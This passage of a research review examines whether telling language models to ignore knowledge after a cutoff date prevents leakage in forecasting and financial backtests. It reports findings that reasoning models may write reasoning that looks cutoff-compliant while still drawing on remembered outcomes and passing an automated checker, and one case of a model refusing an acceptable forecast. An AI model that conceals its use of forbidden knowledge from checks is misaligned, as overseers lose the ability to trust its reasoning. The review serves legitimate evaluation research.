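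The models therefore seem to have known the year of a paper much better than its month. Liu and colleagues suggest that a paper's publication date is a minor detail next to its content, and that pretraining may give it little weight. If so, rewording the prompt would not help much, because an instruction can only make a model apply a date it has stored.

### Having the model check its own answer

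For event dates, the self-check gave the lowest leakage in six of the nine combinations of model and distance, and it was the only prompt that worked on Gemini. For papers, it halved Gemini's leakage rate and brought Claude's down to 40 percent, but did not lower GPT-4o's.

Liu and colleagues found that it often failed because the model did not detect the leak. Given a cutoff of July 2018, for example, GPT-4o listed the paper that introduced BERT, a Google language model. The paper appeared that October, but when GPT-4o checked its list, it answered "No leakage". In 294 such checks it reported a leak 44 times, although about 80 percent of the lists contained one.

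Sometimes a model noticed a leak but repeated it in different words, such as by replacing the date of Facebook's stock market launch with the amount it raised. A model could also reject an acceptable answer and replace it with a leak. When asked to revise a forecast of $256.06 for Microsoft shares, whose real price was $258.09, one model replied that it could not predict future prices and would keep its previous answer.

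In a further test on share prices, a fresh copy of the model judged the answer without seeing the conversation. Compared with having the model check its own answer within the conversation, this cut Claude's leakage from 21.3 to 0.1 percent but raised GPT-4o's from 1.5 to 19.7 percent. Gemini failed to produce a revised answer in 39 percent of cases. Whether a separate judge helps therefore depends on the model.

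Some versions of the check included a hint to consider the company's actual price that day. Like the steps that kept a model in character as a first-year Harry Potter, the hint leads the model to use later knowledge to decide what to hide. A model that knows the true price and moves its forecast away from it will look worse than an honest forecaster.

### Restating the cutoff before answering

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo tried a lighter method. Their base prompt states the cutoff at length and allows only an answer. They then had the model write one or two short lines before answering.

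Self-Recall is a prompt for "ONE short self-positioning statement that makes your stance explicit". For a cutoff in 2005, one of the tested models wrote that its knowledge was limited to information available up to December 31, 2004. Question-Recall is a prompt for one short sentence about facts relevant to the question, with their years. The researchers also combined the two prompts in both orders.

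They compared these with two standard ways to elicit reasoning. One adds "Let's think step by step", and the other has the model write a plan and then carry it out. The table shows the strict score on the counterfactual items, which ask about the consequences of a later event without naming it. The strict score counts only the answer that is right for the cutoff.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
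|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff only | 50.5% | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 32.6% | 61.2% |
| Plan, then solve | 31.7% | 36.4% | 56.4% |
| Restate the cutoff | 64.6% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Recall dated facts | 55.1% | 43.6% | 68.9% |
| Restate, then recall | 66.4% | 58.6% | 70.2% |
| Recall, then restate | 59.7% | 50.2% | 71.2% |

Restating the cutoff accounts for most of the gain. For GPT-4o it added 14 points, and the recalled facts added only about two more. The researchers attribute this to the restriction becoming the model's own stated position, which persists while it writes the answer. This fits the view of a language model as a text predictor, since an answer from 2007 is a less likely continuation after "My knowledge is limited to information available up to December 31, 2004".

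The benefit of restating and then recalling depends on the kind of question. On direct questions about changed facts, it raised GPT-4o from 64.7 to 74.3 percent and Llama from 68.1 to 80.3 percent, but lowered gpt-oss-120b from 80.7 to 78.8 percent. It hardly improved definitions of words. Asked to define "flash mob" with a cutoff of 2003, a model wrote that its knowledge ended before 2003, then described people organizing through social media and viral emails.

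Later knowledge can also leak into the recalled facts. When the question was about the YouTube Partner Program and the cutoff was 2005, one recall line read, "As of 2004, YouTube had not introduced a Partner Program." The answer that followed was correct under the scoring rule, but nobody could have written that line in 2004, before YouTube existed. Another question was about El Salvador's adoption of Bitcoin in June 2021. Under a 2021 cutoff, which rules out everything after 2020, a recall line included the claim that "plans were discussed", which looks like a weaker version of the later event.

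The researchers also ran all the prompts on their 900 historical events, using Llama 3.3 70B and cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The average success rate was 72.0 percent with the cutoff alone, 82.2 percent with step-by-step reasoning, 81.6 percent with the restated cutoff and 89.5 percent with restating followed by recall. The last prompt's success rate stayed between 88.9 and 91.0 percent at all distances. As in *ExAnte*, the prompt with the cutoff alone did worst when the cutoff was closest to the event, though its success rate varied by only about eight points across distances.

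These gains are weaker evidence than the counterfactual scores, because the correct answer is always "No" and a prompt can raise the score just by making the model less likely to say "Yes". The test has no questions about events before the cutoff, such as a battle of 1650 under a cutoff of 1700, which would show whether the model had started saying "No" too often. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem in role-playing models, where a stricter prompt reduced accuracy on questions the models should still have answered.

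Naming the event also makes the question easier, because the model only has to compare the event's year with the cutoff. A model that correctly answers "No" about a war may still draw on knowledge of that war when asked about grain prices or the mood in the capital, which a person living before the war could not do. The counterfactual items come closer to testing this, and GPT-4o still got a third of them wrong with the best prompt.

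### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Asking a model to reason step by step lowered leakage in some tests and raised it in others. GPT-4o's leakage on share prices fell from 86.56 to 5.37 percent, while Claude's fell only from 86.61 to 79.65 percent. On the counterfactual items, step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's strict score.

Part of the conflict comes from differences in the prompts. In the share-price task, the reasoning had to start with the true price on the prompt's date. This gave GPT-4o a number from within the allowed period to work from, which may have helped it more than the reasoning did.

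For event dates, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step" but also told the model to give its answer "without explanation". GPT-4o's leakage fell by 4 to 9 points and Claude's rose by 4 to 8. Because the two instructions conflict, it is unclear how much reasoning the models wrote out, so these changes are weak evidence of how reasoning affects leakage.

The remaining results suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the question. When the question names the later event, reasoning can bring up the event's date, and the model can compare that date with the cutoff. This would explain why reasoning helped Llama with the 900 events, and why it helped most when the cutoff fell in the year of the event. Reasoning also raised GPT-4o's score on direct factual questions from 64.7 to 71.0 percent.

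The same habit does harm when the question concerns only a consequence. Asked when the YouTube Partner Program began, the model reasoned that YouTube started in 2005 and announced the program in 2007, then answered 2007. It had written down the facts it was supposed to leave out, and the answer followed from them. The Tokyo researchers offer a similar explanation, though they did not test it by examining the reasoning across the whole set.

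This need not contradict the earlier finding that reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones on counterfactual items. Reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and they may go back and discard a fact after noticing that it falls outside the cutoff. An ordinary model told to think step by step tends to write one line of argument and accept its conclusion. Consistent with this explanation, asking gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, to think step by step changed its counterfactual score by less than half a point. Later facts can still influence reasoning that looks free of them, and only forecasting tests can detect this influence.

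### Why GPT-4o scored 14 percent in one study and 50 in another

GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4 percent of counterfactual items in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* The 2026 study used the same cutoff prompt and a stricter rule for success, and GPT-4o succeeded on 50.5 percent. The 36-point difference is more than twice the gain from the best new wording.

The 2026 study kept only questions whose present-day answer every tested model got right, while the looser 2025 filter could let others through. A model that already gives the older answer without a cutoff has nothing to change, so it fails the 2025 item even though its answer is right for the cutoff date, as with the Greenland question.

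Looser selection cannot be the whole explanation. If GPT-4o had changed half of its correct present-day answers, a result of 14.4 percent would mean that it had answered only about 29 percent of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing between two options. DeepSeek-R1 also changed its answer on 72.3 percent of the same questions, so they left plenty of room for change.

The answer format also differed, with four options in 2026 instead of two. GPT-4o chose one of the two extra options on only about 6 percent of questions, but the longer list may have helped indirectly, for instance by making the known answer less prominent.

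Some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. The 2025 paper includes counterfactual questions that begin with phrases such as "Assuming you were in 2015", while the examples in the 2026 paper have no such opening. If the phrase was also present in the run without a cutoff, the model may already have given the older answer there, so adding the cutoff would not have changed it. The two groups may also have used different versions of GPT-4o, since OpenAI released several.

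Nobody has run both formats on the same items, so how much each cause contributes is unknown. A prompt's success rate means little outside the test that produced it, and prompts can be compared safely only within a single study.

### Which changes of wording matter

A bare date, such as "Today is June 1, 2019", is the weakest wording that researchers have tested for preventing leakage. The best-supported change is to replace it with an explicit rule about what knowledge the model may use. In *ExAnte*, this lowered leakage for all three models on share prices and for two of the three on event dates, sometimes by a factor of ten. Ding and colleagues also found less leakage with such a rule, though they used different templates.

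Once a prompt contains such a rule, making it more emphatic seems to do little. The 2025 study of prompted cutoffs used two strict prompts, the second of which declared the model "strictly forbidden" from using later information. For DeepSeek-R1, o3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, the two prompts' results differed by less than six points on every type of question, and neither was consistently better.

Having the model write something before it answers can matter more, and whether scores rise or fall depends on what it writes. Writing one line that restated the cutoff raised counterfactual scores by 7 to 14 points, while writing a free-form account of the facts lowered GPT-4o's score by 25 points. The effect of worked examples is also hard to predict. Ding and colleagues found that examples cut leakage in Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from 76.8 to 21.8 percent on event dates but raised it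 from 21.8 to 26.8 percent on Wikipedia facts.

The best prompt for one model can be nearly useless for another, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's event dates show. Most of the detailed comparisons cover models from 2024 and 2025. The 2026 results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro combine several wordings, so they show that leakage persists but not which wording works best for those models.

Training may reduce the dependence on wording. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on written critiques that judge whether an answer respects its cutoff and explain why. The 7-billion-parameter model's leakage on event dates fell to 0.75 percent and stayed below 4.5 percent when the test used a different wording from the training. However, a model that always answered "I don't know" would get a perfect score on this test, since every event in it falls after the cutoff. The Wikipedia results are more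 convincing, because leakage fell from 21.8 to 14.0 percent while the share of facts that the older sources supported rose from 61.7 to 66.2 percent.

These comparisons all measure later knowledge that appears in the answer. Li and colleagues found that prompts can reduce this visible leakage while the model still forecasts better than it does when it truly doesn't know the outcome.

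## Forecasting tests that compare pretended with real ignorance

Li and colleagues measured silent leakage by comparing forecasts under simulated ignorance, where the prompt tells the model to ignore outcomes from its training data, with forecasts under true ignorance, where the events happened after training ended.

### Two sets of questions and one score

The yes-or-no questions came from tournaments on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The researchers tested nine models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Each model gave a probability three times for every question and condition, and the researchers averaged the three.

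Li and colleagues divided the questions by the models' stated knowledge cutoffs, which ranged from April 2024 to January 2025. The early set has 201 questions that resolved before the earliest cutoff, so the training data of all nine models probably included the outcomes. The late set has 276 questions that resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model's training data should include their outcomes.

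The prompted cutoff was always January 1, 2023, before any of the questions resolved. The models answered with and without this cutoff, both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. With the cutoff in the prompt, the early questions test simulated ignorance and the late ones test true ignorance.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. In one published forecast, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4 percent chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 1, 2024. There was no ceasefire, so the forecast scored (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016, which is close to perfect. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 67 percent chance that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space, in June 2025. No country did, so the forecast scored (0.67 − 0)²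 ≈ 0.449. Answering 50 percent to every question would score 0.25.

The first question is from the early set and the second from the late set. Li and colleagues define the gap as

average Brier score on late questions − average Brier score on early questions,

with the cutoff in the prompt. A gap near zero is what a working prompt should produce. A positive gap means that the model forecasts better when the outcome was in its training data.

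### How much of the gap the instruction closed

The cutoff instruction closed 48 percent of the gap the models showed without it, but all nine models still forecast the early questions better.

In absolute terms, the models averaged 0.11 on early questions and 0.24 on late ones, a difference of 0.13. Li and colleagues label the 0.11 figure as simulated ignorance, but it fits the condition without a cutoff better. If the instruction left 52 percent of the 0.13 difference, the remaining gap would be 0.068, which is close to 0.071, the average of the gaps they report with the instruction across the nine models.

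The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap on business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. These figures imply that the gap before the instruction was about 0.11 for business and 0.17 for politics and geopolitics, so the models had a real advantage on both subjects.

Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because so much of the training text covers them. They did not measure coverage, but their explanation fits the finding by Han and colleagues that models suppress knowledge less well in roles that their training data probably cover best. The percentages for each subject are uncertain because the 201 early questions cover six subjects, an average of only about 34 each.

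### Reasoning that looks clean

Li and colleagues hoped that written reasoning would make the models keep to the cutoff, or at least reveal when they didn't. Without a cutoff in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning made forecasts worse on early questions and better on late ones. They interpret this to mean that a model answering directly can retrieve the remembered outcome, and that writing out an argument interrupts the retrieval.

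When the prompt stated the cutoff, reasoning changed the average gap little. The gap rose slightly, from 0.086 to 0.097 for the models classed as reasoning models and from 0.064 to 0.067 for the others.

They then had GPT-4o check the written reasoning for anything that nobody could have known before 2023. It passed 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' texts and 98.2 percent of the other models'. Human reviewers checked a sample of 36 texts and agreed with GPT-4o on 94 percent. So almost none of the texts mentioned later events, yet the forecasts were better than real ignorance would allow.

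The ceasefire forecast shows how this might happen. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that lasting ceasefires within a year are relatively rare and suggested 10 to 20 percent as a rough starting point. Its final answer was 4 percent, which was closer to the truth. There may have been a good reason for the drop, so the case is only suggestive.

Some answers explicitly leaked information from after the prompted cutoff. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100 percent and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. The parliaments voted on Finland's membership in March 2023, after the cutoff.

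The reasoning models had cleaner texts and a larger gap. Li and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for following instructions and for getting the answer right. They argue that when these two goals conflict, a model learns to write an argument that stays within the cutoff but still reaches the answer it remembers.

They did not test that explanation, and the comparison of groups is weak evidence for it. The reasoning group has only three models. The other has six, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which OpenAI also trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning models may also remember more. They scored better on the late questions, where memory cannot help, and their larger gap means they led by even more on the early ones. Better recall of 2023 would produce that larger lead without any learned habit of concealment.

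### Are the later questions simply harder?

The gap measures leakage only if the late questions are no harder than the early ones. Li and colleagues checked this with human forecasts from Metaculus, using only predictions from the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the early set and 0.243 on the late set, a difference of 0.011. The models' scores differed by more than ten times as much.

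This check doesn't account for how far ahead the models had to forecast. The human forecasters had current news, while the models had instructions to use nothing from after January 1, 2023. A model that followed them would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead on the early questions and more than two years ahead on the late ones. Forecasts usually get worse with distance, so even a model that complied perfectly might show some gap.

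The timing of the errors is better evidence. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 around its stated cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's worsened by about 0.17 around January 2025. If growing distance from 2023 were the cause, both models' forecasts would worsen gradually and at the same time.

Li and colleagues also compared the two models on the questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024. These fall after the stated cutoff of GPT-5.1 and before the one that they use for DeepSeek:

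| Questions | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved in the last quarter of 2024 | 0.136 | 0.204 |
| Resolved after both cutoffs | 0.23 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek led by 0.068 on events that it might have read about and trailed by about 0.02 on events that neither model could have read about. This rules out the simple explanations that the late-2024 questions were too hard for every model or that DeepSeek was the better forecaster in general.

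A comparison of two models cannot show much more than that. They come from different companies with different training data, and DeepSeek might have been stronger on the subjects that came up that quarter. The published comparison does not report the number of questions or a margin of error, and results from one pair do not show how large the leak is in the other seven models.

The lead could also come from more recent background knowledge rather than remembered outcomes. A model trained on news from November 2024 will forecast a December event better than one whose training data stopped in September, even if neither has seen the result. Li and colleagues argue that they controlled for this by giving both models the same questions at the same distance from resolution. But by their own figures the models' training cutoffs are four months apart, so DeepSeek had more recent background to draw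 on. Using it would still break a rule that excluded everything after 2022 and spoil a historical test, but it would be a different failure from recalling the answer.

### Passing a quiz and failing a forecast

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones on the counterfactual items in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, but Li and colleagues found that reasoning models had a larger gap between pretended and real ignorance. Both results can be true because the first comes from a quiz and the second from forecasting, which test different things.

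For example, the quiz item on the Tokyo Olympics has an older answer, 2020, which appears in a lot of pre-pandemic text. A model that reasons can recover that answer.

A forecasting question has no older answer for the model to recall. Suppose a prompt set in 2018 asks for the probability that the Games will take place in 2020. A sensible person in 2018 might have said 98 percent. A model that remembers the postponement might say 85 percent and mention that wars cancelled the Games in 1916, 1940 and 1944. Every fact in its argument was available in 2018, and the same model would choose 2020 in the quiz. But the Games did not take place that year, so the model's Brier score is 0.85² = 0.72, while the person's is 0.98² = 0.96 (lower is better). Over many questions, small shifts like this add up to a gap between the scores for pretended and real ignorance.

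To avoid the shift, the model would have to work out how confident an uninformed person should have been. Reasoning helps it identify what to leave out, but gives it no obvious way to check whether a probability has moved for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which reasoning models used a hint in their prompt without mentioning it. A remembered outcome could also influence their forecasts without being mentioned.

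DeepSeek-R1 is the only reasoning model in both studies, and the studies used different questions and prompts, so nobody has yet shown both results under the same conditions.

### Economic figures that a model already knows

This problem matters to financial researchers because they judge trading rules by backtesting, or running a rule on past data to see what it would have earned. If the rule uses information from after the trading date, the test suffers from look-ahead bias and can't show what the rule would have earned. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025. Only 26.8 percent acknowledged look-ahead bias.

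*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested whether instructions can stop a model from using memorized data. GPT-4o was told to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 percent, which it does in about half of all quarters. The model was right for 97.6 percent of quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent of those between then and its real cutoff of October 2023. For quarters after the real cutoff, it was right 40 percent of the time, but this figure is very rough because at most eight or nine such quarters had passed by the date of the paper. The 98 percent figure is not in doubt, and it is higher than any economist achieves when forecasting growth.

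Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no prompt could settle the matter, whatever the results. Let θ be the parameters of a model trained on all the data, and θₜ the parameters it would have had if its training data had stopped at date *t*. A researcher who wants a forecast from date *t* wants the answer θₜ would give, but a prompt to the existing model always returns an answer from θ.

For some tasks, such as copying a company's name out of a document, a model pretending not to know later events and a model that really doesn't know them give the same answer. Their answers may differ on whether a 2007 article about housing sounds optimistic, because a model that has read about the 2008 crash may find the article more worrying than a reader in 2007 would have. When the answers can differ, we can't tell from a forecast alone whether an accurate one comes from skill or memory, or whether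 a poor one comes from lack of skill or from imitating a worse forecaster.

If they are right, the gap that Li and colleagues measured can reveal leakage, but a gap of zero would not prove that there was none. The gap nearly vanished on business questions, where the models may have set their knowledge aside or may have imitated how an uninformed forecaster would score. The difference may not matter to someone who only needs a realistic average score, but it matters a great deal for the safety proposal, which needs a prediction that does not draw on the known outcome.

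Removing names and dates from a document, instead of telling the model to forget them, does not reliably prevent the model from identifying them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of an earnings call with the company's name, places, numbers and dates removed. The model identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. With transcripts from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, it named the company every time. A more modest approach is to test each forecasting exercise for contamination. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model's apparent skill depends on memorization. The test uses questions about outcomes for particular companies and dates to measure the model's recall, then relates that recall to its forecasts.

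### A date changes what the model claims to know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model claims to know from what it can answer. The paper uses 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. A typical question lists each of four possible values twice, once with the claim that the model already knows the outcome and once with the claim that it is only predicting. The model picks one of the eight options, which records both its answer and its claim.

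The researchers then added a date stamp, such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date." The table gives percentages without and with the date:

| Model | Claims to know the outcome | Picks the right value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 → 1 | 76 → 75 |
| GPT-4o | 33 → 4 | 43 → 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 → 0 | 41 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 → 46 | 44 → 43 |

For three of the four models, the date nearly eliminated claims to know the outcome but did not change accuracy. When asked to predict Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as if it were the last day of 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know the outcome and predicted the exact price, $55.51.

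Good forecasting cannot explain GPT-5's score. For prices and economic figures, the researchers counted accuracy only where repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. Random guessing would score about 27 percent overall. On facts from the period GPT-5 knows, 82 percent of the answers it labelled as predictions were right. On later facts, its accuracy was 39 percent. That is above chance, so GPT-5 may have some real skill at these questions, but much less than a backtest would suggest.

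A model's own claims of ignorance are also a poor way to select questions it cannot answer. When researchers simply asked for the values, GPT-5 denied knowing 46 percent of the facts from its training period but still got 75 percent of those right.

The prompt in this test is only a date stamp, the weakest wording in the earlier comparisons, with no rule against using later information, so we can't tell from this test how well a stricter prompt would work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave an explicit instruction, and it also failed. The two studies are not fully independent, because Lopez-Lira and Tang worked on both.

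### Trading agents and earnings forecasts

Trading results can also show a loss of skill past the cutoff. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to buy and sell. All five used GPT-4o and traded NASDAQ-100 shares in the middle of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024, after GPT-4o's cutoff. The market rose by a similar amount in both periods, 13.79 and 13.35 percent.

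The agents' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower in the second period. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of the returns, were 51 to 62 percent lower. The agents' tasks were set in the past, but the researchers did not tell them to forget anything. The model's memory was apparently enough to raise their profits.

The drop in the Sharpe ratio overstates the effect if the researchers subtracted the interest rates of each period. Short-term US rates were near zero in 2021 and around 5 percent a year in late 2024, and subtracting the later rate takes about 2.4 points off a six-month return. A fund that followed the market would have lost about a fifth of its Sharpe ratio with no change in skill. The fall in total returns avoids this problem, but it comes from one pair of six-month periods, and a strategy can suit one market better than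 another. The strategy also still made a profit after a fall of 50 to 72 percent, although the paper's introduction describes returns collapsing to a "statistical zero".

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing important news or replacing price histories with random ones. Between 69 and 82 percent of the predictions stayed the same. Agents that recite remembered outcomes would be expected to behave this way, but so would agents that largely ignore their inputs for any other reason, so the finding supports the main result without proving it.

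But memory does not always improve forecasts. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the earnings per share of 50 American companies. When the prompt gave only the company and the quarter, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly for 87 percent of the quarters before its knowledge began to fade and 31 percent of those after its knowledge had ended. *FinCutBench* also asked for forecasts for the same quarters, supplying only documents from before each quarter began.

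Sol's average forecasting error more than doubled in the later period, from 0.14 to 0.30 percent of the share price. This doesn't show that Sol had been relying on remembered answers, because the error of an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose slightly more, and that model knew little about either period. The later quarters were harder to forecast. The other three models showed the same pattern, and none lost significantly more accuracy than Qwen2.5-72B. Sol could recall most of the earnings figures when asked, but apparently made little use of them when forecasting from documents.

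This result is the best evidence in these studies that leakage depends on the task. A model given a page of accounts may work from those accounts rather than from memory. The result also shows why a comparison of two periods needs a control. Li and colleagues used human forecasters, and an old model that knows neither period would be a useful second control.

*FinCutBench* also had four models rank 30 funds and shares by expected return. In the US market, their performance relative to the older model fell sharply after their knowledge cutoffs, while in China the average change was small and not significant. Leakage alone cannot explain the US drop, because losing that advantage should have brought the newer models level with the older one, and they ended up well below it. Three of the four had only three months of data after their cutoffs, so chance may account for much of the drop.

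### Where a model's knowledge really ends

Every test in this group divides events into those a model has seen and those it has not, and nearly all rely on the cutoff dates that developers publish. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers state a cutoff to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may also refer only to pretraining, while post-training examples can include more recent facts.

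Paleka and colleagues give the example of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. Asked when President Biden met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on November 15 in San Francisco. They add that this may not be a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

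Recent measurements show errors in both directions. Qian and colleagues put the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy on dated facts stays well above chance. *FinCutBench* uses 200 new questions a month, fits a curve that falls from a high level to a low one, and takes the first month at the low level as the boundary.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured | Source of measurement |
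|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | known until mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | known until early 2023 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | known until the third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | low from February 2025 | *FinCutBench* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | low from June 2026 | *FinCutBench* |
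| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | low from June 2026 | *FinCutBench* |

Sol's knowledge seems to run about three months past its stated date, though in repeated samples of the questions some estimates were as early as March, which would fit the official date. Llama's knowledge of these facts ended two and a half years before its stated cutoff. On a different task, *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the stated ones.

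A model's knowledge also fades gradually. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached the low level only in June 2026. The model is partly informed about events in those eight months, so a single cutoff date cannot describe what it knows.

One of Li and colleagues' examples of true ignorance does not belong in the late set under their own rule. The question was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a report of November 25, 2024 that a 60-day deal was close, and gave a probability of 45 percent. The ceasefire began two days after that report. The model evidently had news from late November 2024, two years after its prompted cutoff, and its stated cutoff is January 2025.

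Wrong cutoff dates probably do little harm to their main result. If a model knows of events after its stated cutoff, it will do too well on some late questions. If its knowledge ends before its stated cutoff, it will look properly ignorant on some early questions because it has no outcome to remember. Both errors shrink the measured gap, so the true gap may be larger.

The late-2024 comparison is more vulnerable, because it depends on DeepSeek having information about that quarter that GPT-5.1 lacked. Qian and colleagues found that the knowledge of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, close relatives of the two models compared, ended in the same quarter, the third of 2024. If that cutoff holds for world events, neither model had information about the outcomes, and DeepSeek's lead needs another explanation. The cutoff may not hold, since a model can correctly name the winner of the American election in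 November but not the exchange rate in December. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, and Qian and colleagues could find no official date.

A model's release date is a safer limit, because its parameters normally don't change after that. Paleka and colleagues recommend either using the release date or leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff. Both choices leave fewer usable questions, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that in a small sample, real skill and undetected memory can be statistically indistinguishable. Qian and colleagues suggest using dated facts from the field in question to measure where each model's knowledge ends. Their method is sensitive to how far accuracy must fall before they count the knowledge as gone. With one reasonable change to the thresholds, the lag between where GPT-4o's knowledge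 ended and where it stopped claiming to know grew from one quarter to six quarters.

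## Tests that change only the date in the prompt

Comparing pretended with real ignorance requires two sets of questions, and researchers can rarely be sure that both are equally hard. They can avoid this problem by asking the same question twice and changing only the date in the prompt. If a model has set aside what it knows about a period, a different date should not change its answer. If the answer does change, the date has led the model to use information that the prompt did not contain.

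### The same figures in 2005 and 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), economists at the Bank of Russia, built two tests of this kind for economic forecasts in *Fake Date Tests*. They present their results as preliminary. One of their prompts tells the model not to use any knowledge from after May 15, 2002, except the statistics in the prompt. It gives the current date as May 15, 2005 and says that the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) is 3.0 percent, the economy has grown by 3.6 percent in a year, and consumer prices have risen by 3.5 percent. The model has to forecast the Fed's rate on May 15, 2006 and explain its answer.

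Kimi-K2 Instruct, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, correctly forecast a Fed rate of 5.0 percent for May 15, 2006. It reasoned that the Fed had eight meetings before that date and usually raised rates a quarter of a point at a time, which adds up to two points. The argument uses no information from after 2002, so we can't tell from it whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it.

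In Fake date test I, the researchers run the prompt again with the current date changed to February 15, 2030. The three figures and the 2002 cutoff stay the same, but the figures' labels change to match the new date. The forecast is now for February 2031, which no model's training data can cover. Both current dates are at least three years after the cutoff, so neither prompt allows the model to use recent news. A model that follows the cutoff has the same information in both runs and should give the same spread of forecasts. If the spreads differ, the model most likely used knowledge of the years after 2002. This report calls this the three-year test.

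Fake date test II, or the same-day test, moves the cutoff to the real forecast date, so that both prompts allow knowledge up to May 15, 2005. Researchers usually set up historical forecasts this way. The prompt dated 2005 may now lead the model to use speeches, policy announcements and newspaper reports from that spring, while the prompt dated 2030 gives it little reason to do so. Eliseev and Seleznev call a difference that arises this way context bias. A model forecasting from a date after its training ended will have no such background, so its record on past dates would overstate how well it forecasts.

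If a model passes the three-year test but fails the same-day test, context bias is the likely cause. If it fails both, it may have either problem or both. However, someone who uses a date stamp to make a model write as of May 2005 wants it to use background knowledge up to then. A model can therefore fail the same-day test by doing what a historian would want.

### None of the models passed

Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, none of which reasons at length before answering. They used 80 dates, one per quarter from May 2005 to February 2025. For each date, they collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the 2030 date for each of three variables: the interest rate, inflation and economic growth.

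To compare two sets of 100 forecasts, they measured the largest gap between the two distributions. They then shuffled the dates among the forecasts 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled sets had a gap at least as large. Because each model had 80 chances to fail, they multiplied its smallest p-value by 80. The result was at most 0.008 for every model and variable, the lowest figure that 10,000 shuffles can produce (80 × 1/10,000). All three models failed both tests on all three variables.

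A single clearly different date out of 80 is enough to fail, so a failure alone does not show how widespread the problem was. It was common in the same-day test, where Kimi-K2's interest-rate forecasts differed at the 5 percent level on 66 of the 80 dates. On 8 of the other 14, the Fed's rate was already at zero after the 2008 crash or during the pandemic, and the two prompt dates produced practically identical forecasts.

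The differences were largest around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic of 2020. The table gives published examples, with the forecast under the real date before the slash and the one under the 2030 date after it. Each number comes from one answer, so the table illustrates the shifts but does not measure their average size.

| Test, real date and variable (one year ahead) | Kimi-K2 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
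|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year, November 2008, interest rate | 0.0 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| Three-year, May 2021, growth | 3.5 / 0.1 | 2.1 / 0.1 | 5.2 / −0.8 |
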